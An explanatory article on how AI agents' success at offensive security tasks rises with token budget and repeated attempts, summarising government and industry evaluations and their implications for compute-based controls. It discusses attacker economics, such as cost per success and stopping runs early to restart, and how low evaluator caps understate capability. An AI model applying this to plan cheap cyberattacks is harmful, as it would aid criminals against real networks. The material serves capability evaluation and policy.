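# How AI Hacking Ability Grows with Inference Compute, and What That Means for Controlling It

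## What is measured when hacking ability is plotted against computing budget?

Large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can do much of the work of hacking. They read code for weaknesses, write programs that exploit them, and move from one machine in a network to the next. Their success depends on both the model and how much computing power the user gives it while it works. Researchers measure the effect of that computing power by plotting success on security tasks against a budget, usually counted in units of text and sometimes in dollars. The plot matters to governments and AI companies because computing power costs money and, in principle, leaves traces. Limits on chips or checks on customers might hold attackers back if successful attacks need a lot of computing power, but would miss most attackers if they need little.

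### Computing power at training and at use

Training compute is the computing power a developer uses to produce a model by adjusting its internal parameters until it performs well. Inference compute is the computing power used each time someone runs the finished model on a task. In late 2024 OpenAI released a "reasoning" model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering and so uses more inference compute per answer. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that this improved results on some science and mathematics tests as much as ten times more training compute would have. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) warns that rapid growth in inference could undermine rules that classify models by how much compute was used to train them.

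Evaluators usually approximate inference compute by counting tokens, the pieces of text (often a word or part of one) that a model reads and writes. A token from a large model takes more computation than a token from a small one, and usually costs more, so token counts are more reliable for comparing one model's performance at several budgets than for comparing two models.

The size of the budget also depends on which tokens are counted. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts every token the model reads or writes, including its intermediate reasoning. Most of these are tokens it reads, because an agent (a language model that acts in steps and sees the result of each) rereads its growing record every time it acts. An agent that writes 1,000 tokens at each of 20 steps writes 20,000 in total but reads about 190,000, not counting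 anything its tools return. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on security agents, reports a ratio of about ten to one in practice. Only a small part of a 50-million-token budget is therefore new text written by the model.

The software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions is called a scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), deliberately used a simple one, in which the model reasons, uses a tool such as a command line, looks at the output and continues. They treat their results as a lower bound because the same model might do better with a more elaborate scaffold and the same number of tokens.

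A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once. The smallest window among the tested models held 200,000 tokens, far below the planned budgets, so the study used context compaction to allow longer runs. Once the running record passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced earlier turns with a summary written by the model. The run could then continue, though the model might lose details that the summary omitted. Without compaction, an agent could stop improving simply because its context window was full.

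### Flaws, exploits and the tests

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working program or input that uses it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not know about, so named because they have had zero days to fix it.

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and some tests isolate one of them. ExploitBench, which appears in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gives the model a vulnerability and measures whether it can build a complete exploit. A working exploit may still fall well short of an attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, describes how OpenAI's model found a new flaw in a common browser and used it to run its own code. But the testers had switched off one of the browser's protective layers. Under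 ordinary settings, a complete attack would have needed another flaw to get past that layer.

The simplest kind of test is the capture-the-flag task, or CTF, a self-contained puzzle whose solution reveals a secret string. An agent succeeds if it submits the string, and there is no partial credit. AISI's suite has 71 CTFs, covering skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Each puzzle is designed to have a solution, so a failure must be due to the agent, its scaffold or its budget. Memorised answers would spoil the measurement, so Irregular keeps its own tasks private, as *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* explains. The main weakness of CTFs is that each one tests a skill in isolation, whereas a real intrusion requires many skills in sequence.

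AISI's cyber ranges are simulated networks of machines, services and vulnerabilities that form a chain, and the attacker starts with a foothold. Its range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Performance can be scored by how often a model completes the whole range or by how many steps it completes on average, and the two scores can give quite different impressions. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model completed the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts but got through 22 of the 32 steps on average. The average captures progress that a pass-or-fail score would miss, but it can rise for a long time before any run reaches the goal.

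Ranges have been easier to attack than real networks. AISI points out that this range had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. This affects any plot of hacking ability against budget, because a longer run in such a setting has no downside for the agent except the tokens it uses. On a watched network, every extra hour of probing is another chance of discovery, so extra compute may help less there than it does on the range. AISI has since made its ranges harder. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents the newest, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in.

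In the third kind of test, agents look for unknown flaws in real software. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite comes close to this, with 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Irregular plants no flaws but sets concrete objectives that testers can verify, such as altering data without authorization. Some challenges require a new vulnerability, while others can be solved with a known one in a realistic configuration. Open-ended searches have an even looser standard for success. When AISI had several models look for flaws in a staging environment with the same defences as its live system, it judged them by whether their findings were worth patching.

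A failed run against a real program is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many flaws the program contains or whether a given objective is attainable. The agent may have missed something, or there may have been nothing to find. For open-ended searches, it often makes more sense to count flaws found per unit of spending than to compute a success rate. This measure is familiar from fuzzing, which finds bugs by feeding a program very many automatically generated inputs.

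### One long attempt or many short ones

Someone with a budget of 50 million tokens can use them all in one run or divide them among ten runs of 5 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability* calls these serial and parallel allocation. In a single long run, the agent can explore, notice mistakes and build on what it has learned, but it may use most of its budget pursuing a bad early guess. Each separate run gets a fresh guess but has to start from nothing.

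Whether one long run is better than ten short ones depends on how much connected work the task requires. No model that AISI tested completed "The Last Ones" on a budget below 30 million tokens. This suggests that ten runs of 10 million tokens would all have failed, while one run of 100 million could have succeeded. For a short puzzle that depends on one good idea, the ten runs may well be better.

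To compare the two fairly, McFadyen and colleagues hold the total budget fixed, give each of *k* runs an equal share, and calculate pass@k, the chance that at least one run succeeds. This measure assumes that somebody can tell which run succeeded. That is usually a safe assumption in hacking, where a submitted string is right or wrong and an exploit works or doesn't, but it would be a large one in medicine or law. In AISI's cyber tests, the agents also learned whether they had completed the task, but nothing about partial progress.

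### The cumulative success curve

The plot itself is a cumulative success curve, the share of runs that have succeeded by the time each has used a given number of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues define it as follows. Let *s*ᵢ be the final score of run *i*, which for a CTF is 1 if the agent solves the task and 0 if it does not, and let κᵢ be the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. The run counts as zero until κᵢ and as *s*ᵢ from then on. Averaging over all *N* runs gives the height of the curve at *t* tokens:

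S(t) = (1/N) · Σᵢ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

The last factor equals 1 when κᵢ is at most *t*, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an agent attempts one task five times, with a cap of 50 million tokens per run. Three runs succeed, after 1, 4 and 20 million tokens, and two reach the cap without succeeding. The table shows the results these runs would have had under lower caps.

| Cap per run (million tokens) | Successes | Cumulative success | Tokens used by all five runs (millions) | Tokens per success (millions) |
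|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 2.5 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 40% | 17 | 8.5 |
| 20 | 3 | 60% | 65 | 21.7 |
| 50 | 3 | 60% | 125 | 41.7 |

One set of long runs is enough to estimate the success rate at every smaller budget, which saves a lot of money. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) simulates token limits after the fact, counting a run as a failure at any limit it had reached without succeeding. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) does the same with dollars, marking a finished run as failed if it cost more than 80 cents. Both methods assume that the agent would have behaved the same way under the smaller cap, but an agent that knew it had little to spend might have worked differently.

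Researchers usually draw the horizontal axis so that every doubling of the budget takes up the same width. In the example, going from 1 to 4 million tokens is two doublings, and going from 4 to 20 million is slightly more than two. Each step adds 20 percentage points, so the plot is nearly a straight line. This pattern is called log-linear scaling, and AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found roughly this pattern in its own tests. The straight line still means that each further gain takes more tokens than the one before. Here the second success took 3 million tokens more than the first, and the third took another 16 million.

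The right-hand end of the curve needs the most care, because if success is still rising at the token cap, the final score is only a lower bound on what the agent could do. McFadyen and colleagues check for this by comparing success at the cap with success at half the cap, and they count growth of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens as a plateau. By that test the example has flattened at 50 million tokens, since no run succeeded between 25 and 50 million. If the researchers had stopped at 20 million, the same runs would have shown success rising from 40% to 60% between 10 and 20 million, or about 66 points per tenfold increase. Five runs are too few to settle the matter, since three successes in five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%.

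A time limit, a cap on the number of steps, or poor handling of the context window can also flatten the curve. Running out of tokens doesn't prove that more of them would have helped. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, one model hit its 2.5-million-token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a public set of CTFs, but raising its budget substantially made almost no difference.

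Most published curves pool many tasks, so an average of 60% could mean that the agent always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest, or that it solves every task in 60% of its attempts. An attacker who can retry would much prefer the second agent. McFadyen and colleagues therefore separate reach, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, from reliability, how often it solves the tasks within its reach.

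Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. The table's last column gives this measure in tokens. It can favor a smaller budget even when a larger one would raise the success rate. In the example, success keeps rising up to 20 million tokens, but if these five runs are typical, stopping each attempt at 1 million tokens and starting again uses the fewest tokens per success. AISI expects cost per success to be high at very small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds, then to fall, and to rise again once extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong.

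### Why the shape matters for control

Two agents might both succeed in 60% of runs at 50 million tokens, but at 1 million tokens one might succeed in 55% and the other in only 5%. They would score the same on a test at the full budget. Yet a limit on computing power would barely hinder someone using the first agent, while it could keep a lone criminal using the second well behind a state. McFadyen and colleagues therefore want results from both ends of the curve. The high end indicates what well-resourced actors could achieve, and the low end indicates how accessible misuse is to everyone else.

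Decisions about releasing a model also depend on the budget. OpenAI rates a model "Critical", its most serious level for hacking ability, if among other things it can develop working zero-day exploits for many well-defended real-world systems without human help. The definition doesn't specify a budget, so a tester who stops early may rate a model below Critical even though an attacker with a larger budget would find that it meets the definition. Testers sometimes set a low cap deliberately. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI limits each task to 2.5 million tokens to keep models comparable over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do.

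Converting the token axis into money indicates how high the barrier is. In the tests that AISI published in March 2026, a CTF run capped at 50 million tokens cost about 10 dollars on average and always less than 60. A private individual could therefore afford a single attempt at any point on that curve. Money becomes an obstacle only when a result takes very many attempts or far longer runs. As token prices fall, the same sum reaches further along the curve, even if the model stays the same.

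## How does success rise as an agent is given more tokens?

Until late 2025, giving an AI agent more tokens on a security task usually made little difference, and evaluators set their budgets accordingly. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the full report on the international exercise in which extra tokens barely helped on Cybench. It found that both tested models reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens. Repetition in the transcripts may explain this, since an agent stuck in a loop uses extra tokens to repeat itself. In 29% of one model's runs, the agent made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row, and in 55% it restated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next.

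### Late successes

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular reported that newer models had broken this pattern. Each organisation ran part of its private test suite on models from before November 2025 and on models released during that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where in each turn the model acts and sees the result. Both used some form of context compaction. Success rose with the budget for both groups of models, but the newer ones kept improving for longer, benefiting from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed.

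Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded these tasks as beyond the models' ability. The long runs were fairly cheap, averaging about $10 each at AISI. Irregular paid under $1 per run on its easier challenges, up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, and close to $100 on a few of the hardest. Testing becomes expensive because a reliable estimate requires running many tasks several times each, which an attacker with a single target doesn't need to do.

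AISI cautions that the samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate the success rates precisely, so more runs could shift the curves and the points where they flatten. It also can't say exactly how much of the gain comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. The older and newer models ran in the same type of scaffold, so the difference between them probably comes from the models. The height of any one curve is less certain. With a better scaffold, for instance, an agent might solve more tasks at small budgets, which would raise the curve and leave less room for extra tokens to improve it.

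### What each extra point costs

To show why the log-linear pattern in its results matters for risk assessment, AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million.

Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens multiplies the budget by 25, which is log₂ 25, or about 4.64, doublings. The 25-point gain therefore comes to about 5.4 points per doubling. With *t* in millions of tokens and *S* in percent, the line is:

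S(t) = 5 + 5.4 · log₂(t / 2)

| Budget (million tokens) | Success | Extra tokens since the previous row (millions) | Extra tokens per point gained (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | – | – |
| 4 | 10.4% | 2 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 15.8% | 4 | 0.7 |
| 16 | 21.2% | 8 | 1.5 |
| 32 | 26.5% | 16 | 3.0 |
| 64 | 31.9% | 32 | 5.9 |

Each row adds the same 5.4 points but costs twice as much as the row before. If 50 million tokens cost $60, the top of AISI's range, going from 2 million to 4 million tokens costs $2.40, and going from 32 million to 64 million costs about $38. A determined attacker could easily afford either step.

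On this line, every additional 25 points requires 25 times the budget. Success would reach 55% at 1.25 billion tokens, for about 1,500 dollars per attempt at the same price, and 80% at about 31 billion tokens, for about 37,500 dollars. The line has to bend before roughly 780 billion tokens, where it would put success at 105%. It also fails at the low end, where it reaches zero at about 1 million tokens and goes negative below that. A log-linear trend can only describe the middle of a curve that flattens at both ends, and we can't predict from that straight section where the upper bend will come.

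### Why the rise is smooth, and where it flattens

One explanation for the smooth rise is that longer tasks need more tokens. In its follow-up work, AISI took 78 of its own CTFs and 211 software tasks from METR, a research non-profit, and compared the time a skilled human needs for each task with the fewest tokens any tested agent had used to solve it. Tokens rose with human time as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long takes an agent about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. This is only a rough guide to scale, because it rises more steeply than the exponent implies. A working week is only about 40 times as long as an hour, which would turn a few million tokens into at most a few hundred million.

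If a test suite contains tasks that take anywhere from minutes to hours, each doubling of the token budget lets the agent solve more of them. The slope of the curve then depends partly on which tasks the testers chose. With the same models, a suite with more five-to-twelve-hour tasks would have produced a curve that started flatter and ended steeper, so a figure like 5.4 points per doubling can't be applied to attacks on real networks.

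A success curve can flatten because few tasks in the suite remain unsolved. In the Cybench tests in *Beyond Success Rate*, raising the spending cap from 80 cents to 2.10 dollars per run increased the success rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 from 56% to 74%, and that of DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, from 76% to 86%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6 points, with an uncertainty range that included zero. It had already solved 91.5% of the tasks for under 80 cents, so it had few left to solve.

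A curve can also flatten while there is still plenty of room for improvement. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on fourteen open-ended problems with no known best answer, such as packing shapes tightly or speeding up programs for graphics chips. Each agent had up to 100 million tokens per problem. The paper compared the best solutions found at different budgets and converted the results into Elo ratings, the chess system in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. All four agents kept improving up to the largest budget, but the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens peaked early and then shrank. By the end, it had fallen below the 400 points expected from simply making ten times as many independent attempts.

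Elo ratings have no maximum, so the agents' slowdown can't have come from approaching a perfect score. Expert human contestants kept improving for days on some similar problems, which also suggests that the agents had room to improve. None of these problems involved hacking, so the result doesn't show at what point gains in hacking would slow. But it makes it risky to assume that a straight-line trend measured up to 50 million tokens will continue to 500 million.

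### Ten models at 50 million tokens

Success has not yet flattened in this way on AISI's short security puzzles. McFadyen and colleagues analysed results for ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Each model had attempted 71 CTFs five times with a cap of 50 million tokens. By their plateau test, all ten were still improving with more tokens.

The test's bar is low, since a model counts as still improving if it has just two more successes between 25 million and 50 million tokens. Each curve rests on 355 runs, so each success raises it by about 0.28 percentage points. Still, all ten models had these late successes, which should have been rare if 50 million tokens were enough to show everything the models could do. The result is good evidence that the cap was too low to show the models' full ability, but weak evidence about how much another tenfold increase would add.

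Results were more mixed on "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, where runs could use up to 100 million tokens. Three of the five models tested were still improving at that limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had leveled off at a low level, apparently because it could get no further. Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, had also leveled off, but at a high level, though on average it still did not complete every step. Success can therefore stop rising with more tokens for both very weak and very strong attackers.

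The agents probably benefited from being told whether they had completed the task, because they knew when to stop and when to keep looking. McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of this feedback outside security by running five other benchmarks with and without it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, going from the usual budget to a much larger one added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it added 11.9 points with feedback and 11.4 without.

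Feedback also made little difference to the budget's effect on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out through a command line. Hacking tasks resemble these more than they resemble exam questions, because the agent can usually try something and see what happens. Feedback may therefore have raised the CTF curves only slightly, but this is a guess because the study included no CTF runs without it. Feedback could help more in a search for unknown flaws, where an agent may struggle to tell a real vulnerability from a harmless crash.

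### Do software tasks behave differently?

Software engineering agents seem to benefit much less from large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues raised the token budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of coding problems from real software projects, from about 16 million to 30 million, and the score rose by 0.3 points. On TerminalBench, they raised it from about 7.3 million to 10 million, and the score rose by 1.3 points.

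However, these budget increases were small, at slightly less than one doubling for SWE-Bench Pro and less than half a doubling for TerminalBench. The gains per doubling were about 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 2.8 points on TerminalBench. TerminalBench performance was therefore still rising appreciably, and all six models tested on it passed the same test for continued improvement that the models passed on the CTFs.

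Much of the apparent contrast between software tasks and hacking comes from measuring them over different token ranges. Published evaluations of coding agents already use fairly large budgets, so tests that add more tokens miss the gains made at smaller budgets. When AISI measured from 1 million to 10 million tokens instead, performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25%.

Success on SWE-Bench Pro does seem to level off, partly because most agents that failed had settled on a wrong answer rather than run out of tokens. With feedback, the agents solved the problem in 69% of runs. The testers stopped nearly all the other runs because the agent had submitted essentially the same answer at least three times in a row. Only 0.3% of runs used up their tokens, compared with 13% on TerminalBench. Some of the stopped agents might eventually have changed course if allowed to continue,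 so the stopping rule may account for part of the plateau.

AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. This fits the results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark where larger budgets made almost no difference, but it doesn't fully explain those on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents can also run code. Seeing that an attempt has failed may not help much if the agent has no other idea to try.

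### When a bigger budget stops being good value

Cost per success can be modest even when successes are rare. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* describes a model that solved a cryptography challenge in only 1.7% of its runs. Each run cost 3.81 dollars, so the cost per success was 224 dollars, which many criminals could afford. On another challenge, which required moving through a network and exploiting a publicly known flaw, the success rate was 4.16% and the cost per success was 965 dollars.

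Most of that money went on failures. On the network challenge, a successful run cost $7.15 on average, while the average over all runs was $40.18. A successful run stops when it reaches the goal, but a failing one can continue to the limit of 1,000 turns. At least half of the successes must have cost no more than twice their average, or $14.30. If Irregular had stopped every run at that point, it would have kept those successes and paid at most about $690 for each. A generous limit can therefore make an attack look more expensive than necessary.

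Such estimates can be very imprecise when successes are rare. For example, one success in 24 runs would give a rate of 4.16%. If that were the whole sample, the true cost per success could plausibly be from about $190 to $38,000.

The same reasoning explains why AISI expects cost per success to fall and then rise with the budget. Raising the cap lets more runs succeed, but every run that hasn't yet succeeded also uses the additional tokens, and as the cap goes up, fewer of these runs are about to succeed. If S(t) is now the share of runs that have succeeded by *t* tokens, and S′(t) is the slope of the curve at that point, the number of tokens needed for one additional success is:

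(1 − S(t)) / S′(t)

The average number of tokens per success falls as long as the next success takes fewer tokens than the average so far, and rises once it takes more. With log-linear scaling, the rate of new successes per token, S′(t), halves each time the token budget t doubles, so each additional success takes more tokens than the last.

In AISI's example, where success rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, a cap of about 3 million uses the fewest tokens per success, assuming the straight line continues down to zero success. The average is about 54 million tokens per success at a cap of 1.5 million, 36 million at a cap of 3 million, where only 8% of runs succeed, and 129 million at a cap of 50 million. Raising the cap slightly above 50 million would take about 450 million more tokens for each additional success.

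If every run had the same chance of success, the cheapest way to get one success would therefore be to stop each run at about 3 million tokens and start again. This could be badly wrong for a mixed set of tasks, because the 8% might all be easy tasks, and no number of short runs would then solve the hard ones. AISI and Irregular each plotted cost per success for a selection of difficult challenges, and both found the expected dip.

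*Beyond Success Rate* reports that raising the cap for DeepSeek v4 Flash from 80 cents to 2.10 dollars increased the cost per solved challenge from 1.03 dollars to 1.45. These figures divide the cost of three runs on every challenge by the number of challenges solved in an average round, so the cost per successful run rose from about 34 cents to 48. The larger cap produced about twelve more successful runs at roughly 1.50 dollars each, which is still very little but over four times the average under the smaller cap.

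Which measure is more useful depends on the attacker. A criminal group trying the same attack on thousands of companies can tolerate a low success rate, so cost per success is a good guide to what it can afford. Irregular points out that a failed attack on one sensitive, well-guarded system may alert the defenders or close off the way in. Such an attacker might willingly pay for a much longer run to get a better chance of succeeding the first time.

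### How the budget changes estimates of progress

The choice of budget also affects how fast hacking ability appears to be growing. Evaluators often track progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on over a third of its CTFs and used expert estimates for the rest. It then estimates how a model's success falls as tasks get longer, and takes the length at which success is 80% as the time horizon. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024.

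A token cap lowers the time horizon because the longest tasks tend to need the most tokens, so they are cut off first. In AISI's follow-up, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the estimate for the best current models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a similar result from Lyptus Research, which measures the horizon at 50% reliability. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex went from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when its budget rose from 2 million tokens to 10 million. In each case, the horizon grew by a smaller factor than the budget.

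A larger token budget makes progress look faster because it increases newer models' time horizons by a larger factor than older models'. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents ...* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one.

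Both ranges are much shorter than 4.7 months, even though AISI made that earlier estimate with the same small budget of 2.5 million tokens. The earlier estimate covered a longer period and did not include Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, both of which performed well above the trend. So the difference between 4.7 months and 45 days partly reflects the arrival of stronger models, not just token budgets.

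The size of the 60% difference is less certain than its direction, because AISI's suite has few tasks long enough to test the best models. In May 2026, its longest task took an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took 8 hours or more. AISI reported that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token cap, and that success rates without the cap were too high to calculate a time horizon. The later estimates come from a statistical fit with a penalty term, which can give a finite horizon even when a model fails almost no tasks. But a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task in the May suite, so it depends on extending the fitted curve beyond those tasks.

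## What do repeated attempts and search add?

An attacker whose agent has failed can let the same run continue with more tokens or start again from nothing. Suppose every fresh attempt at a task has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the next. All *k* attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

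pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent with a 30% chance of success per attempt has an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts and a 97% chance in ten. At 1% per attempt, it needs about 230 attempts for a 90% chance.

### Reliability and reach

The formula applies to one task at a time, and it can mislead badly if *p* is an average over many tasks. The table compares two imaginary agents that both succeed in 15% of single attempts. The first has a 30% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest. The second has a 15% chance on every task.

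| Attempts per task | Half the tasks at 30%, half at 0% | Every task at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 5 | 42% | 56% |
| 10 | 49% | 80% |
| 20 | just under 50% | 96% |

A test with one attempt per task can't distinguish the two agents. More attempts make the first agent reliable on the half of the tasks it can solve, but it still can't solve the other half. The second agent can solve every task, though not reliably, and an attacker can make up for that by running it more times.

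In practice, *p* is rarely exactly zero. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) points out that a model that gives every possible text some probability would eventually write any solution. Whether a model solves a problem in practice therefore depends on how many attempts it gets. Some problems stay out of reach even with many attempts. In the paper's tests, the Pythia models, a family of small language models, solved none of the CodeContests programming problems with 10,000 attempts at each. Security evaluators usually make five or ten attempts, so a failure in their tests is much weaker evidence that a task is out of reach. Ten failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true chance of success as high as about 26% per attempt.

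McFadyen and colleagues count a task as solvable only if the model succeeds in at least two of five runs. A task with a 15% chance of success per attempt would meet that standard only about one time in six, yet an attacker with 20 attempts would very probably solve it. Their measure understates what an attacker who can retry many times could do.

Newer models had more of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks within reach and solved those tasks more reliably. Between the oldest model, from April 2025, and the newest, from April 2026, the estimated chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by about 49 percentage points. Reliability on tasks within reach rose by about 22 points. An attacker repeating attempts with the old model can make up for its lower reliability much more easily than for its shorter reach.

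### Why scores keep creeping upward

Brown and colleagues measured the effect of repetition on mathematics and programming tasks, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs to fix, an open-weight DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. That is about 5 points for each doubling of the number of attempts. The gains on several other tasks were also close to log-linear, and a power law often fitted them well:

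−log(share solved) ≈ a · k^(−b)

The positive constants *a* and *b* depend on the model and the tasks. Once most tasks are solved, the left side is close to the share of tasks still unsolved, so that share shrinks as a power of the number of attempts.

This slow improvement is puzzling, because the pass@k formula implies that failures on each task fall much faster, at an exponential rate. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found that failures did fall exponentially on each of 128 mathematics problems. Improvement across the whole set was slow because a few problems had a tiny chance of success per attempt.

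A made-up benchmark with four equal groups of tasks shows how this works. The column labels give the chance of success in a single attempt.

| Attempts per task | 50% group | 5% group | 0.5% group | 0.05% group | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 13.9% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40.1% | 4.9% | 0.5% | 36.4% |
| 100 | 100% | 99.4% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 60.9% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 39.4% | 84.7% |

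The agent goes from mostly failing to nearly always succeeding on each group within about two tenfold increases in attempts. By the time it nearly always succeeds on one group, its success rate on the next has already risen substantially, so the benchmark score rises by 22 to 25 points with every tenfold increase, even though the agent itself doesn't improve.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the power law has exponent *b* exactly when the number of tasks whose chance of being solved in one attempt is near *p* varies as p^(b−1) for very small *p*. A smaller *b* means more of the tasks are extremely hard. Halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, which is twice as many if *b* is 1 and about ten times as many if *b* is 0.3. Without a tail of very hard tasks, the unsolved share falls faster than any power law.

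An attacker with one target can't learn much from such a curve or from the benchmark average of 61%. A hundred attempts will almost certainly be enough if the target resembles the 5% group, but they will probably all fail if it resembles the 0.05% group.

The curve is also hard to extend beyond the number of attempts tested. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) tried to predict success over up to 1,000 attempts from an average of 1 to 100 attempts per problem. They found that the usual method, fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the success rate and the number of attempts, often predicts badly. Some datasets may not follow a power law, and others may follow one only at numbers of attempts the evaluator hasn't tried.

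Their alternative estimates the spread of difficulty from the successes and failures on each problem. It predicted the results of 10,000 attempts per problem more accurately than earlier methods. However, it assumes that every problem has some chance of being solved, so its forecast always rises toward 100% and could not reveal a true ceiling like the 50% in the earlier example. This is a serious limitation for a regulator who wants to know whether some attack is beyond a model at any plausible budget.

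### Repeated attempts at security puzzles

In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested repeated attempts at security tasks with small open-weight models. They further trained Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters on simulated records of CTF solving, then gave the original and further-trained versions up to five attempts per puzzle. An attempt succeeded only if the model found the exact secret string, or flag.

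On NYU CTF Bench, a set of university-level puzzles, the trained 14-billion-parameter model solved 7.7% of the puzzles with one attempt and 9.6% with two. The untrained version went from 2.0% to 3.0%. The trained models' gains shrank as the number of attempts approached five.

If every puzzle had been equally hard for the trained model, a second attempt would have raised its success rate from 7.7% to 14.8%. The rate rose only to 9.6%, which suggests that the model was fairly reliable on a few puzzles and had almost no chance on the rest. If p is the model's chance of solving a given puzzle in one attempt, its chance of solving it within two is 2p − p². The average of p² over the puzzles is therefore 2 × 7.7% − 9.6%, or 5.8%. Dividing this by 7.7% gives an estimated 75% chance that the model would succeed again on a puzzle it had just solved. The same calculation gives 50% for the untrained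 version.

These estimates are rough, because 7.7% of the 192 usable puzzles is only about 15, and the second attempt added about four. Still, the untrained model with two attempts was far behind the trained model with one, and it trailed at every number of attempts tested. Training let the model solve puzzles that the untrained model could not solve in five attempts.

Repeated attempts are only useful if they differ, so the models generated text with some randomness. That randomness also made each attempt less likely to succeed. In a separate test without it, the trained model solved 9.9% of the puzzles in one attempt, slightly more than it solved in two attempts with it.

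In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found similar diminishing returns with a larger open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder. They gave it up to ten attempts on three public sets of CTFs, and its success rate rose significantly, but by less with each further attempt. All these models are weak by the standards of late 2026, so the results are better evidence of the curve's general shape than of how much a current model would gain from a second attempt.

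### The value of an automatic check

A correct solution is useful only if someone can pick it out from the failures. Brown and colleagues measured how much this matters on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, using a small Llama 3 model. At least one answer was correct on 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts per problem, and on 98.4% with 10,000.

They then tried to choose one answer per problem without looking at the solutions, by taking the most common answer, using a second model to score the candidates, or combining the two. The largest improvement from any of these methods over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Taking the most common answer can't work when the right one appears once in a thousand attempts, and the scoring model was poor at finding rare correct answers.

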